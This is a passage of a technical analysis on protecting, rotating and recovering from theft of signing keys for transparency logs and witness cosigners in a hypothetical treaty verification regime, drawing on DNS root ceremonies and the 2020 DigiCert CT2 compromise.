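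Some accounts attribute the delay to the manufacturer's exit from the market. Wessels and Arends mention only the end of support and the change of vendor. A maker can stop supporting one model and still sell others, so their account confirms a hardware delay but not a market exit. Either way, a custodian can't get repairs or security updates for the device that holds its key.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a schedule published by the part of ICANN that looks after the root key, shows how much work a change of hardware involves. Staff copied the 2023 key to a second site in July of that year, but later abandoned it and generated its replacement on new modules in April 2024, which delayed the change by about a year. They destroyed some of the old modules in April and August 2026, and plan to delete the 2017 key in April 2027. The next day they intend to generate another root key and install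 six more modules. If the plan holds, the change will have taken three years, from the first new modules to the deletion of the 2017 key.

A thirty-year treaty would go through several generations of such devices. The custodian can reduce the disruption by changing keys and hardware together, and by buying only modules whose guaranteed support lasts a few years longer than the planned life of the key, to allow for delays. It should also buy from two makers and use a different key on each maker's modules. If one maker ended support, the custodian could switch to the other key, as long as verifiers had already accepted it.

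The people who attend ceremonies change too. Between November 2023 and November 2025, IANA's schedule lists replacements for seven of the outsiders who hold cards or keys needed at ceremonies or for recovery. A treaty would have to replace all its original key holders at least once, and probably several times, so it needs a rule for choosing new ones that works even when governments are on bad terms.

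### Past thefts and AI intruders

The 1% theft rate in the table has little evidence behind it. The root key has the best record of any key discussed here, and IANA (2026) reports its sixteenth consecutive audit without exceptions, for the period to the end of November 2025. But an audit checks whether staff followed their procedures, so it can't prove that nobody stole the key. Even if sixteen years passed without a theft, the risk could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 17% a year, because a 17% yearly risk would still produce sixteen years without a theft one time in twenty.

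The theft rate of the 2010s may not hold once AI systems can carry out network intrusions by themselves, since one attacker could then try many more targets. It would therefore be unwise to plan thirty years of key custody on that rate. At 5% a year, the chance of at least one theft over the treaty rises from 26% to 79%, whatever the rotation schedule. A hardware module would still make the key hard to copy, but an intruder who controls the computer connected to the module may not need a copy, because he can use the module to sign.

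### Frequent changes for the log key and rare ones for the root keys

The DNS root key is much less exposed to such an intruder than a treaty's log key would be. ICANN normally uses it at about four ceremonies a year, whereas a log key would sign a checkpoint every hour and would have to stay connected to a network. The DNS root has a second key for everyday signing, which its operators replace every three months. Resolvers don't need to do anything when this key changes, because the root key signs each new one. The operators have therefore changed the everyday key dozens of times since 2010 and the root key only twice.

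A treaty log could use root files to divide the work in the same way, with officials meeting once a year to authorize the next log key. Verifiers' software would then accept the key without anyone installing it by hand. If a ceremony failed, the log could keep using the old key while the officials tried again, so the 25% chance of at least one failure with yearly keys would matter much less than it seems to in the table. This arrangement helps only if the agency also rebuilds the signing computer, or at least checks it thoroughly, when it changes the log key. Otherwise, an intruder already inside the computer could use the new key as easily as the old one.

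The root keys could then last perhaps ten years and be replaced together with their hardware. The parties should still publish each successor long before they need it. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) planned a standby period of nearly two years for the latest DNS root key. For most of that time, most resolvers already trusted the new key, so ICANN could have switched to it early if someone had stolen the old one.

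## What a stolen log key does to records already signed

When someone steals a log key, the parties have to decide what to do with everything that key signed. A checkpoint dated 2033 looks the same whether the custodian signed it that year or a thief signed it in 2040 and backdated it. *Forward-Secure Signatures with Optimal Signing and Verifying* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2001) calls this an inherent weakness of ordinary digital signatures, because a leak discredits even the signatures made before it. The main case to learn from in Certificate Transparency is the suspected theft of a DigiCert log key in May 2020.

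### The break-in at DigiCert's CT2 log

DigiCert managed the servers of its CT2 log with Salt, a program that controls many computers from a central one called the master. The master publishes jobs, which the other servers fetch and run. In March 2020 the security company F-Secure discovered that anyone who could connect to a master could skip its identity check and publish jobs. According to The Hacker News (2020), Salt's makers released a fix on 29 April. F-Secure announced the flaw the next day, warned that a competent attacker could exploit it within 24 hours, and reported that a scan had found more than 6,000 masters exposed to the internet.

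Rowley (2020), in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability*, announced on 3 May that an intruder had used the Salt flaw to break into CT2 the evening before. CT2's Salt master had a public address because DigiCert had set up the log before its hosting company offered private networks and Salt supported a private connection. The intruder could have used the master to retrieve the log key.

Rowley doubted that the intruder had taken the key. The intruder had made his presence obvious by running other services on the servers, and he would have needed to know how the system was laid out to fetch the key. TechTarget's *Critical SaltStack vulnerabilities exploited in several data breaches* describes how attackers used the Salt flaw that same weekend to install cryptocurrency-mining software at the blogging platform Ghost and the software maker Xen Orchestra. CT2's intruder may well have wanted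 only computing power too. But DigiCert had no proof that he had left the key alone, so Rowley thought it safer to assume that he had taken it. Another participant, Matt Palmer, asked whether Salt could record what remote users did, but Rowley did not address the question in his replies.

Within weeks, DigiCert's assumption that the attackers had access to the log key was circulating as fact. Böck (2020) told newsletter readers in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that the attackers had access, without mentioning that this was an assumption.

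The damage stayed within one log because DigiCert ran its other logs and its certificate business on separate systems. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) explains that the company had planned to end CT2's signing on 1 May, the day before the break-in, but had postponed this after industry feedback.

A treaty custodian should expect an intruder who is harder to notice than one who installs mining software, which attracts attention by overloading servers. An intelligence service that wanted a log key would copy it and leave. A hardware security module makes copying the key harder, and one with a tamper-proof count of its signatures would also show the custodian whether anyone else had used the key inside it.

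### Ten hours between signing and publication

Rowley first treated SCTs issued after 7 p.m. on 2 May as suspect. Less than two hours later he moved the cutoff back to 5:00:02 p.m., the time on the last good checkpoint, because no SCT issued after that time appeared in a tree signed before the theft.

He gives times in Mountain Standard Time (MST), seven hours behind UTC, and confirmed this when another participant asked whether he meant daylight time. DigiCert's statement puts the limit an hour earlier, at 5 p.m. Mountain Daylight Time, but The Hacker News quotes the same statement with "MST". Standard time is more likely to be right because it puts the checkpoint just after midnight UTC and its publication at exactly noon UTC, which fits a twelve-hour schedule set in UTC.

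| Event | DigiCert's time (MST) | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the last good checkpoint | 2 May, 17:00:02 | 3 May, 00:00:02 |
| Suspected theft | 2 May, 19:00 | 3 May, 02:00 |
| Publication of that checkpoint | 3 May, 05:00:00 | 3 May, 12:00:00 |
| Log stops accepting certificates | 3 May, 17:00:40 | 4 May, 00:00:40 |

The log published its last good checkpoint ten hours after the suspected theft. By then a thief could have signed a different checkpoint and dated it midnight, so anyone who first saw the checkpoint at noon had to trust DigiCert about when the log had signed it. Nobody in the discussion suspected DigiCert of lying about this, but in a treaty dispute another party probably would suspect the log's operator, so only a date recorded by an outsider should count.

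### Why Chrome accepted another day of timestamps

DigiCert advised certificate authorities to replace any SCT that CT2 had issued after the 5 p.m. limit. Chrome set a later one. O'Brien announced that Chrome would retire CT2 on 19 May, and that embedded SCTs would keep their limited value if dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log had stopped accepting certificates. Corey Bonnell pointed out that Chrome's limit allowed SCTs from about a day when a thief might have held the key. He asked whether O'Brien had simply used the time of DigiCert's announcement or had evidence that the key was safe.

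O'Brien answered that the cut-off affected only the minimum number of SCTs that a certificate needs from logs in good standing at the time of issue, and did not depend on when anyone might have misused the key. If he had set it at 2 May, some certificates issued on 3 May would have fallen below the minimum, even though another approved log had also recorded them. The earlier date would have given users no extra protection, because a certificate also needs an SCT from a log in good standing when the browser checks it, and no SCT from CT2, whatever its date, could meet that requirement after the log was retired. O'Brien therefore chose the earliest time that broke no certificates. He had also considered removing CT2 from Chrome altogether, but that would have made millions of certificates fail.

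In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Ayer explains that the minimum number of SCTs is meant to force careless certificate authorities to include spares in case a log fails later, not to prove that a log recorded a certificate. A forged SCT therefore does little harm in Certificate Transparency.

O'Brien gave a similar reason for treating theft like any other log failure. Chrome already treats nearly every failure as deliberate, which it can do because certificates carry SCTs from several logs. A known theft therefore gives it no reason to respond differently.

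Suppose a thief with CT2's key wants browsers to accept a false certificate. He forges a CT2 timestamp dated 1 May. The cut-off doesn't stop him because, as Barker (2009) points out, a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless verifiers can trust its source. But the browser also requires a timestamp from another log in good standing. To get one, the thief has to submit the certificate to that log, where monitors can see it.

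A treaty with one log per data centre would have only the forged signature and its invented date to judge a record by. Moving the cut-off from 4 May to 2 May, or any other day, wouldn't help, because the thief could choose an earlier date. The treaty would need either a second log for the same data centre, with a different key on a separate system, or dated cosignatures from witnesses.

Stealing two logs' keys is harder than stealing one, but a thief can keep the first key until he gets the second. At the 1% yearly risk assumed earlier, a key used for thirty years has a 26% chance of being stolen, so the chance of both being stolen is about 7% if the risks are independent. They wouldn't be independent if both logs ran on the same vulnerable software.

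### Combining a stolen key with a log about to close

Ayer's attack on a log that is about to shut down, from his reply to O'Brien's announcement about CT1, needs only one stolen key, which belongs to a different log:

1. Browsers have retired log A because somebody stole its key. They still give some weight to embedded SCTs that A appears to have issued before its retirement.
2. Log B, which belongs to another operator, announces when it will shut down.
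3. Just before that time, the attacker gets a genuine SCT from B for a fraudulent certificate, and no monitor reads the entry before B goes offline.
4. The attacker forges an SCT from A with an old date and presents the certificate with both SCTs. The forged one makes up the required number, and B still counts as a log in good standing because browser makers haven't retired it yet.

The certificate would have met Apple's rules. Chrome was dropping its requirement for one SCT from a log run by Google, but that requirement was still in force and would have blocked the attack. The attack stops working once browsers retire B. In CT1's case, the attacker would have had the 20 days between the shutdown and Chrome's cut-off.

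A retired log's key remains dangerous for as long as verifiers accept its old signatures, which for a treaty would be decades. A state could exploit this if the inspectorate accepted signed receipts as proof that a data centre had declared a job. The state would submit the record to one log minutes before that log closed, forge a receipt from another log whose key had leaked, and claim to have declared the job, though no inspector had been able to read the declaration.

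The inspectorate can prevent this by never accepting a receipt as proof. It should instead require an inclusion proof under a checkpoint that a quorum has cosigned, because a thief who has only the log keys can't forge the cosignatures. It should also reject any receipt dated before the job it describes, which would catch a forger limited to old dates.

### Which old records to accept

Those cosigned checkpoints also give the inspectorate a way to sort old records after a theft. It would proceed as follows:

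1. It establishes the earliest time at which the thief could have had the log key.
2. It finds the largest checkpoint for which at least six of the nine witnesses dated their cosignatures before that time.
3. It accepts every record under that checkpoint as one the custodian entered.
4. It looks for other evidence on each later record in dispute.

The rule works because each witness checked the custodian's signature when it cosigned, and on that date only the custodian could have made it. A thief can now make a matching signature, but he can't add the witnesses' old dates without their keys, and the theft of witness keys is a separate problem.

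Standards for digital signatures support this approach. The draft sixth revision of NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) accepts that an old signature may still be valid after an adversary obtains the key, if the signature and the signed data have been protected from alteration since before then. *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) covers authorities that sign dated statements about documents. If an authority's key leaks, no statement signed with it can be trusted on the signature alone. A complete record of the genuine statements, or a second statement from a different authority, may still distinguish genuine statements from backdated ones. Witnesses would provide that second statement for every checkpoint.

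Under Adams, whether a key's earlier statements remain valid also depends on the reason given for retiring it. If an authority retires an uncompromised key and gives the reason in its revocation notice, earlier statements remain valid, but if the notice gives no reason, verifiers must treat everything the key signed as invalid. A treaty's trust list should therefore give the reason for each retirement as well as the date, so that a verifier in 2055 can tell a planned replacement from a theft.

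The earliest possible date of the theft is much harder to establish. In his reply to Bonnell, O'Brien mentioned that a stricter choice than 2 May would be the date, months earlier, when CT2 first deployed the vulnerable software. An attacker who knew of the flaw before F-Secure did could have taken the key at any time from then on.

### A theft discovered fifteen months late

Suppose a data centre's log opened on 1 January 2031 and grows by a million records a year. The agency signs a checkpoint every hour, the witnesses cosign it, and the inspectorate keeps every checkpoint.

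| Date | Event | Records in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2036 | The agency starts using a new key on a new computer, whose software has an undiscovered flaw | 5,164,000 |
| 1 September 2036 | An intruder leaves his first known trace on the computer | 5,667,000 |
| 1 December 2037 | The agency finds the trace, reports a possible theft and changes the key | 6,915,000 |

A record from November 2035 causes no difficulty. It lies under thousands of checkpoints that the witnesses cosigned before the stolen key even existed.

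A record from March 2037 is in doubt because the intruder had probably broken in by then. If the inspectorate dates the theft from the first trace of the intruder, about 1,248,000 records are in doubt.

Whether a record from June 2036 counts as doubtful depends on how strict the rule is. Nobody has found a trace of the intruder from before September, but a skilled intruder deletes his traces, and the computer was vulnerable from its first day. The inspectorate should therefore treat records as doubtful from 1 March, although this adds another 503,000. It should choose a later date only if it has good evidence that the key was still safe then, such as an inspection of the computer. If it started from the first trace, it would also have to reopen settled cases whenever investigators found an earlier trace.

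This gives the agency another reason to change the log key and rebuild the signing computer every year, besides limiting how long a thief has a working key. If it had done both again on 1 March 2037, and the first trace of the intruder dated from September 2037, the doubt would reach back only six months before that trace. The agency would lose this benefit if the intruder kept access through the rebuild.

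Doubtful records still have some value, since the intruder may never have signed anything. Between the first trace and the discovery, the agency would have published 10,944 hourly checkpoints. Their cosignatures rule out the removal or alteration of records, but the intruder may have added some.

The inspectorate could resolve most of the doubt about which records are genuine with a second signature. If the data centre signs each record with its own key before submitting it, and the agency never holds that key, an intruder at the agency can't invent a record that passes the check. An ordinary computer could test all 1.75 million signatures in minutes. For the few records that fail or somebody disputes, inspectors could compare copies that other parties received at the time, look at the site's electricity use, or re-run the declared job.

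### Keys that can't sign for the past

Cryptographers have also tried to solve the problem in the signature scheme itself. In a forward-secure scheme, a thief who steals the current private key can't use it to forge signatures for earlier time periods. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* (2002) credits Anderson with the idea and Bellare and Miner with the formal definition.

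The definition divides time into numbered periods, and the public key stays the same throughout. At the end of each period, the signer computes the next private key from the current one, then erases the current one. Every signature includes its period number. The scheme is forward-secure if someone who steals the private key in period 12 can't feasibly produce a valid signature on any new message for periods 1 to 11, even if they have already obtained genuine signatures on messages they chose.

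A simple version of such a scheme uses the same kind of hash tree as a log. An agency that wants 52 weekly periods starts with a random secret, hashes it to get the second week's secret, hashes that to get the third, and so on. Each secret produces one week's key pair. The agency computes all 52 public keys in advance, combines them in a hash tree, and publishes the root as the log's public key for the year. It then erases everything except the first secret. Each signature comes with that week's public key and an inclusion proof of at most six hashes, or 192 bytes. Every week, the agency computes the next secret and erases the old one.

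A thief who breaks in during week 12 finds that week's secret. He would have to reverse the hash function to get week 11's, but he can compute the secrets for weeks 13 to 52 as easily as the agency can. Forward security therefore doesn't protect anything signed after the break-in, and the agency still has to discover the theft and replace the public key. By contrast, pre-rotation, where the custodian publishes a hash of the next key in advance, prevents the thief from choosing the next key but doesn't stop him from forging past records.

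Slow computation was an early obstacle to forward-secure signatures. Itkis and Reyzin proposed the first forward-secure scheme that signed and verified as fast as one of the most efficient ordinary schemes. A log that signs only one checkpoint an hour could use even a slow scheme.

The erasure is harder to guarantee. If a backup keeps week 3's secret, a thief who finds the backup can sign for week 3 and every later week. EthSystems' *Forward-Secure Signatures*, a guide for practitioners, warns that manufacturers have shipped signing devices whose firmware got the hashing step or the erasure wrong, and recommends auditing the two steps separately. The guide is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the risk is plausible because a device that fails to erase a secret still produces valid signatures.

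Outsiders also can't confirm that an agency has erased its old weekly secrets, and it could keep them to backdate checkpoints later. Witness cosignatures protect against backdating by the agency as well as by thieves, so forward security would add little to a checkpoint that already has a quorum of cosignatures. It would be more useful for signatures that no witness sees in time, such as those a data centre puts on its records while its network connection is down.

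Some designs for AI audit records don't yet cover stolen keys. In *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, Kao (2026) proves that nobody can forge evidence of an event in his system if the hash function and signatures are sound, but the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't have the signing key. Kao leaves forward security and attackers who steal keys during operation to future work.

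### A state that falsely reports a theft

A custodian that regrets what it signed has a reason to claim that somebody stole its key. *Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods* mentions signers who want to repudiate a document they signed earlier. WoTrus at first offered a leaked key as one possible explanation for the entries missing from its log.

Suppose that in the example above there never was an intruder. In November 2037 an informant gives the inspectorate a copy of a forbidden program, and its hash matches a record that State X's agency logged on 1 March 2037. On 1 December X announces that a thief has had its log key since the previous September and must have planted the record. The inspectorate can't rule this out, just as DigiCert couldn't rule out a theft at CT2. The treaty could settle the matter by one of three rules:

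| Rule | If a thief really planted the record | If X is lying |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures stop counting from the date of theft that X gives | X rightly escapes blame | X escapes blame |
| X must answer for everything signed before it gave notice | X must answer for a forgery | X must answer for the job |
| X may dispute a signature for 90 days, after which it is final | X must answer for a forgery it found too late | X must answer for the job |

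The first rule would make the log almost useless against a dishonest state. X could wait until somebody found an incriminating record and then date the theft just before that record. It could even publish its own private key, which would make the leak real. Web browsers can presume a theft whenever in doubt because the presumption does them little harm, but in a treaty it would help the party under suspicion.

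The second rule takes that choice away, since notice given in December 2037 can't affect a record from March. It also gives X a strong reason to guard the key and report a theft quickly. But if X discovers a real theft late, it could be blamed for a record that a rival planted.

The third rule has some support in Adams's standard, which suggests that the parties' policy can set a period in which a signer may declare its key compromised. Until the period ends, verifiers may not be able to rely on the signature. The standard leaves the length to the parties. A longer period gives honest victims more time to declare a compromise but makes verifiers wait longer for certainty. A thief who stays hidden past the end of the period gets the same result as under the second rule.

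X's claim that the record was planted is weaker for a cosigned log than for a single signed document. Between 1 March and 1 December, X's agency would have published 6,600 hourly checkpoints, all covering the disputed record. The agency's next checkpoint would have exposed a thief who had only the key. X must therefore claim either that the intruder controlled the agency's database for nine months, or that he inserted the record once and nobody noticed. If the treaty required the agency to compare the log with the data centre's signed submissions every month, X would also have to explain eight or nine reports that showed no discrepancy.

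X should probably have to answer for every record that a quorum cosigned before X gave notice, but be allowed to rebut a particular record with evidence. A missing or false data-centre signature would be good evidence, while a general claim that the computers were insecure would not. X shouldn't have to answer for a checkpoint that no quorum cosigned, whatever its date. Otherwise a thief could keep the key for years and produce a false checkpoint during a crisis.

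The treaty can also limit the harm to an honest victim by making an unrebutted record grounds for an inspection instead of proof of a violation. A state that had run no forbidden job would then face an unwelcome inspection, but it could still clear itself.

Any rule based on notice depends on custodians reporting thefts promptly. In the CT2 discussion, Palmer asked whether whoever designed or approved the exposed system had worked on DigiCert's other logs, so that others could check those too. Sleevi objected that people wouldn't learn from failures if they feared attacks for every mistake, and Alex Gaynor argued that blaming individuals distracts from faults in the system. Palmer's question was reasonable, since a custodian that left one signing computer exposed may have done so elsewhere. But officials who expect punishment may say nothing and hope that the thief never uses the key. A treaty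 could require a full technical account and checks of the custodian's other systems, while guaranteeing a replacement key without a penalty.

Someone outside X also needs to confirm the date of the notice, or X could claim that it reported the theft before anyone found the record. X should deliver the notice to the inspectorate and the witnesses at the same time, and each recipient should sign and date a receipt. A thief might send a false notice in X's name but would achieve little, because the inspectorate would call the agency and at worst replace the key.

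## Replacing and distrusting witness keys

After a thief takes a log key, the inspectorate relies on the witnesses' cosignatures to tell genuine old records from forged ones. Over thirty years the witnesses will also replace their keys, and some will have keys stolen or leave the treaty. Adding a witness's new key to the trust list isn't enough, because a cosignature proves little unless the witness still has a record of what it signed before.

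### What a witness has to store

A witness stores its own private key, the log keys it accepts, and the latest checkpoint of each log. In the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, it files each checkpoint under the log's name, so a log that changes its key keeps its history with every witness. If the witness has never cosigned a checkpoint from a log, it treats the old size as zero and expects an empty consistency proof. It then cosigns any checkpoint with a valid signature from the log. The documentation for *Witness* (2025), a program for running witnesses, calls this trust on first use.

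Möller, in *Meaning of a single cosignature*, asked other Sigsum participants what such a first cosignature proves. His own answer was that it describes only the witness, which now has the information it needs to detect later changes to the log. After Sigsum added dates to its cosignatures, Möller divided the meaning of a cosignature into three claims:

1. The witness has seen this tree published by this log.
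2. On the stated date, it was the latest tree the witness had seen from the log.
3. The tree includes every record from the log that the witness has ever cosigned.

The third claim is trivially true for a witness that starts with no stored checkpoint. If a new witness joins in January 2040, when a log holds nine million records, its first cosignature shows that those records existed in that form on that day, but not whether anyone altered record 3,000,000 in 2035.

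Möller later concluded that a log's history matters little to someone deciding whether to accept an entry, because the cosignature is evidence that the log has published the entry in a way that is hard to "un-publish". That is reasonable for a software update installed within days, but an inspector asking about a record from 2034 needs the history. A new witness can acquire some of it by getting from the inspectorate an old checkpoint with a quorum of cosignatures, and requiring the log to prove consistency with that checkpoint before the witness cosigns anything.

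### Handing over to a new key

A witness that replaces its key should carry over everything except the old private key. transparency-dev's *The GCP OmniWitness*, the manual for a widely compatible witness program, strongly recommends generating a fresh key for a witness. The operator should use that key only to sign checkpoints that extend those the witness signed earlier, unless the witness is brand new.

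The easiest handover changes only the key and keeps the same computer and database. The protocol lets a witness return several cosignatures on one checkpoint, so an agency could sign with both keys for three months while verifiers install the new key. The witness would compare each new checkpoint once with a single stored checkpoint before signing with both keys.

If the agency also moves to a new computer, its staff should stop the old key, copy the stored checkpoint, and only then start the new key. Suppose they instead copy the checkpoint at noon, when the log has 5,000,000 records, but leave the old computer running until one o'clock. By then the old key has cosigned about 114 more records. The new computer still has the noon checkpoint, so a dishonest custodian could show it a version of the log in which those 114 records are different. An honest agency would then have issued valid cosignatures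 for two conflicting versions of the log.

The agency should also publish a handover statement signed with both the old and new keys. It would contain the new public key and, for each log, the name, the accepted log keys, and the size and root hash of the last checkpoint cosigned with the old key. At about 100 bytes per log, the statement for 100 data centres would be about 10 kilobytes. The list keeper should publish it too, because a thief who later obtains the old key could sign a different statement.

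A witness that loses its data but keeps its key is more dangerous than one that changes its key. Verifiers see an unbroken series of cosignatures from a familiar key and assume the witness has compared each checkpoint with the previous one, when it has started again from nothing. Restoring an old backup causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Google says it won't reset the data or change the keys of its staging witnesses without a good reason, but it may do either to its development witnesses without notice. A treaty witness that loses its data should stop signing until it has recovered the largest checkpoint it cosigned. It should ask several parties for copies, since a dishonest custodian could send it an older checkpoint.

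Operators have little experience regularly changing witness keys. IPng Networks promises to change the keys of two witnesses every year until 21 December 2029, but those witnesses are for testing and staging, and its production witness has no launch date.

### How many witnesses a split view needs

With n witnesses and a quorum of k, any two quorums share at least 2k − n witnesses, because they have 2k places between them and only n witnesses to fill those places. With nine witnesses and a quorum of six, any two quorums share at least three witnesses.

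A dishonest custodian who wants both versions of a log accepted therefore needs three witnesses, or three stolen witness keys, to sign both. He can show one version to three of the remaining six witnesses and the other version to the other three, so that each version gets six cosignatures. The log also keeps working with up to n − k witnesses absent, which is three here. If the quorum were raised to seven, he would need five double signers, but the log could tolerate only two absences.

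Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring 8 of 15 cosignatures for one of the Sigsum project's logs. A colleague replied that an attacker who controlled the log and one witness device could then create a split view, because each version could get seven cosignatures from honest devices and the eighth from the compromised one. He still thought the policy was a reasonable start, because the easiest way to attack the devices was probably through their software updates, and a bad update could compromise all fifteen as easily as one.

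The formula's weak point is that it gives the number of witnesses that must sign both versions, but not how hard it is to make them do so. *Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) describes the project's first general-purpose policy for production use, which has three witnesses run by three companies. Rudberg acknowledges that it is a weakness that all three companies have the same parent company. A treaty could have the same problem if three of its nine agencies belonged to one military alliance or bought their signing computers from one supplier.

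The overlap also disappears if different parties trust different witnesses. As one message on the Sigsum mailing list points out, a log could show completely different trees to two groups with no witness in common without anyone noticing. Rival blocs would be in this position if each accepted cosignatures only from its own agencies.

### Old keys that still count

Careless key replacement can remove the overlap between quorums even if nobody lowers the quorum. Suppose agencies A, B and C replace their keys, and the list keeper adds the new keys but leaves the old ones as separate entries. The list grows from nine keys to twelve, while the quorum stays at six. Two quorums then need not share a single key, because 2 × 6 − 12 = 0.

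In January 2041 a dishonest custodian gets hold of the three old keys, perhaps from discarded hardware. He shows a false version of the log to agencies D, E and F, which cosign it because it correctly extends the last checkpoint they saw. He adds three cosignatures with the old keys, making six. The true version also gets six, from A, B and C with their new keys and from G, H and I. D, E and F seem to be absent from the true version, which the rules allow. Nobody has stolen a key in current use, and no agency has behaved dishonestly.

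Verifiers can't prevent this just by counting each agency once, whichever of its keys signed, because the false version has cosignatures that appear to come from six different agencies, A to F. The old keys also need an end date, after which their cosignatures don't count. An early version of Sigsum's policy code gave every log and witness key such a date.

The thief can get around an end date by backdating his cosignatures to 2035. The handover statements guard against this by recording that the old keys last signed a checkpoint of five million records. An old-key cosignature on the ten-million-record checkpoint of 2041 must therefore be false, whatever its date. For a checkpoint of fewer than five million records, the verifier can ask for a consistency proof up to the five-million-record one. The thief can then use the old keys only to cosign checkpoints consistent with the log's genuine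 history.

Verifiers still need to count agencies rather than keys. If they counted keys, A, B and C, with two listed keys each, could produce six cosignatures by themselves. No other witness would have to see the false log, so the three agencies and the custodian could even rewrite records from before the key change. An agency also has two keys during a planned overlap, or permanently if it signs in two formats, as IPng's witnesses can.

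Software can express the rule with nested groups. *Policies and web-friendly format*, an exploratory proposal on Sigsum's mailing list, includes a group that needs a signature from any one of its three keys and counts as one member of a larger group. haydentherapper has proposed two levels of quorum for Sigstore, a software-signing system, with one quorum among the witnesses in each trust domain and another among the domains. Any change would need signatures from a quorum of root key holders, so that a log's operator couldn't quietly switch to a single witness under its own control. For the treaty, each agency would be a group of its current and former keys, and six of the nine groups would have to sign.

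Deleting the old keys would be the opposite mistake. In *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, mchack-work gives the example of the TKey, a small security device that comes with a proof of logging. If the maker removes a retired witness from the policy, a device whose proof depends on that witness fails verification even though nothing is wrong with it. mchack-work suggests keeping the old policies and choosing among them by date. Participants in the Sigstore discussion likewise wanted to give policies validity periods and keep the keys of closed witnesses. Rudberg's approach is to leave released policies unchanged and publish each revision under a new name.

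A treaty should also keep every earlier list of witness keys and every earlier quorum rule. It should choose which list and rule apply to a checkpoint by the checkpoint's size, as it would for log keys, rather than by its date, which a forger can invent.

### When a witness key is stolen or signs both versions

A thief with one current witness key can backdate cosignatures, but he still needs the log key and five more witnesses to complete a quorum. As with a stolen log key, the inspectorate should assume the theft happened on the earliest possible date and count only the cosignatures from that key that it received before then.

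If one witness key has been used to cosign both versions of a log, the inspectorate can retire the key at once. Whether the agency keeps its role is a separate decision, as it is with a custodian, because a thief may have used the key.

If the agency itself was dishonest, its earlier cosignatures become doubtful too, and the inspectorate has to recount the cosignatures on each affected checkpoint without them. A checkpoint that had nine still has eight, but one that had exactly six falls below the quorum. Custodians should therefore collect every cosignature they can, even after reaching six. If an old checkpoint has too few, a later one with enough trustworthy cosignatures also covers its records, but it proves only that they existed by the later date. That might be only an hour's difference if checkpoints are hourly.

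### A witness that accepts the wrong log key

An attacker can also poison an honest witness by getting its operator to accept the wrong key for a log, as in the "Data centre 14" example. Deriving a log's name from its key prevents this, but a log that keeps its name when its key changes is still vulnerable.

How much the attacker can invent depends on what the witness has stored. If the witness has never cosigned the log, the attacker can make up its entire history. Otherwise, the attacker's checkpoint must extend the stored one, so he can only add false records to the end. Either way, the true log's next checkpoint won't match the one the witness now holds. If the witness's operator has accepted the false key in addition to the genuine one, this looks like fraud by the real custodian, because a correctly signed checkpoint has failed the consistency check. The protocol allows a witness to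 keep such requests as possible proof of misbehaviour, so a hostile state could use the attack to frame a rival.

Three poisoned witnesses leave six honest ones, just enough for a quorum. If a fourth were poisoned, the log couldn't get any new checkpoint accepted. One mistake could poison four witnesses, because operators of public witnesses load their log keys automatically from shared lists. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a witness that updates its lists every 15 minutes, and IPng's two witnesses update theirs every 3 and 17 minutes. If a wrong key got into a shared list and the software didn't check it further, several witnesses could accept it within the hour.

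The developer who posted about the attack to Sigsum's mailing list suggested other remedies besides key-derived names and linked successor logs. Witness operators should document how they check a log's name and any new key for it, and log operators should say what checks they want a witness to make. If a witness accepts a wrong key anyway, verifiers must stop relying on that witness for the log, but the developer suggested not holding an honest mistake against the operator's reputation.

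For a treaty log with a lasting name, a witness should accept a new log key only after these checks:

1. The old log key or the log's root keys have signed the change, or the inspectorate has confirmed that they can't.
2. The new key appears in the trust list, and the custodian has confirmed it through a separate channel, such as a telephone number exchanged in advance.
3. The first checkpoint signed with the new key extends the one the witness has stored. A new key is never a reason to delete the stored checkpoint.

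The witnesses also shouldn't all switch at once. If three accept the new key on Monday and check their stored sizes and root hashes against the custodian's records before the next three follow, a wrong key can corrupt only the first three, and the other six can still form a quorum.

A poisoned witness can't delete the false checkpoint and carry on, because that would break its claim that each tree includes everything it has ever cosigned. It should publish the false checkpoint, end its old key's validity for that log at the last genuine checkpoint, and start again with a new key. Other witnesses' checkpoints can help it rebuild its history.

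### Cosignatures that include the witness's name

*Transparency Log Cosignatures* defines two cosignature formats. In the older one, which uses the common signature algorithm Ed25519, the witness signs a message containing the date and the checkpoint, and its name appears beside the signature as an unsigned label. In the newer format, which uses ML-DSA, the signed message includes the witness's name.

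The difference matters when verifiers count agencies. Agency Y could submit agency A's public key to the trust list as its own. With Ed25519, Y could then copy each of A's cosignatures and replace the label, and the copy would verify as Y's. Y would appear to be a reliable witness without checking a log, and A's work would count twice. With ML-DSA, the copy would fail to verify as Y's because the signed message contains A's name. A list keeper can also stop Y by refusing duplicate keys, but with ML-DSA the copy fails even if the keeper misses the duplicate.

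An honest operator can cause similar confusion by using one Ed25519 key for two witnesses. If only one of them also promises to keep a full copy of the log, someone could present the other's cosignature as if it carried that promise too. The specification therefore requires a separate key for each Ed25519 witness and recommends ML-DSA for new systems.

Names in signatures will also help if an inspector in 2055 has to establish which agency cosigned a checkpoint twenty years earlier. A name that doesn't mention a ministry would be sensible, since a government may reorganise its ministries while remaining in the treaty.

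The ML-DSA signature format doesn't cover extra lines after the root hash, where a custodian closing a log might mark a checkpoint as final. The specification *tlog checkpoint* recommends the same format for the log's own signature, so anyone could remove the mark without invalidating the witness's signature or the log's. The log's final size should go in the trust list instead.

### When a witness state leaves the treaty

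A departing agency may stop cosigning, or go on cosigning with less to lose if someone catches it signing two versions. The list keeper should end its key's validity on the day it leaves and keep the key for checking old cosignatures. Whether the parties also need to change the quorum depends on how many witnesses remain:

| Witnesses | Quorum | Must sign both versions for a split view | Can be absent |
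|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

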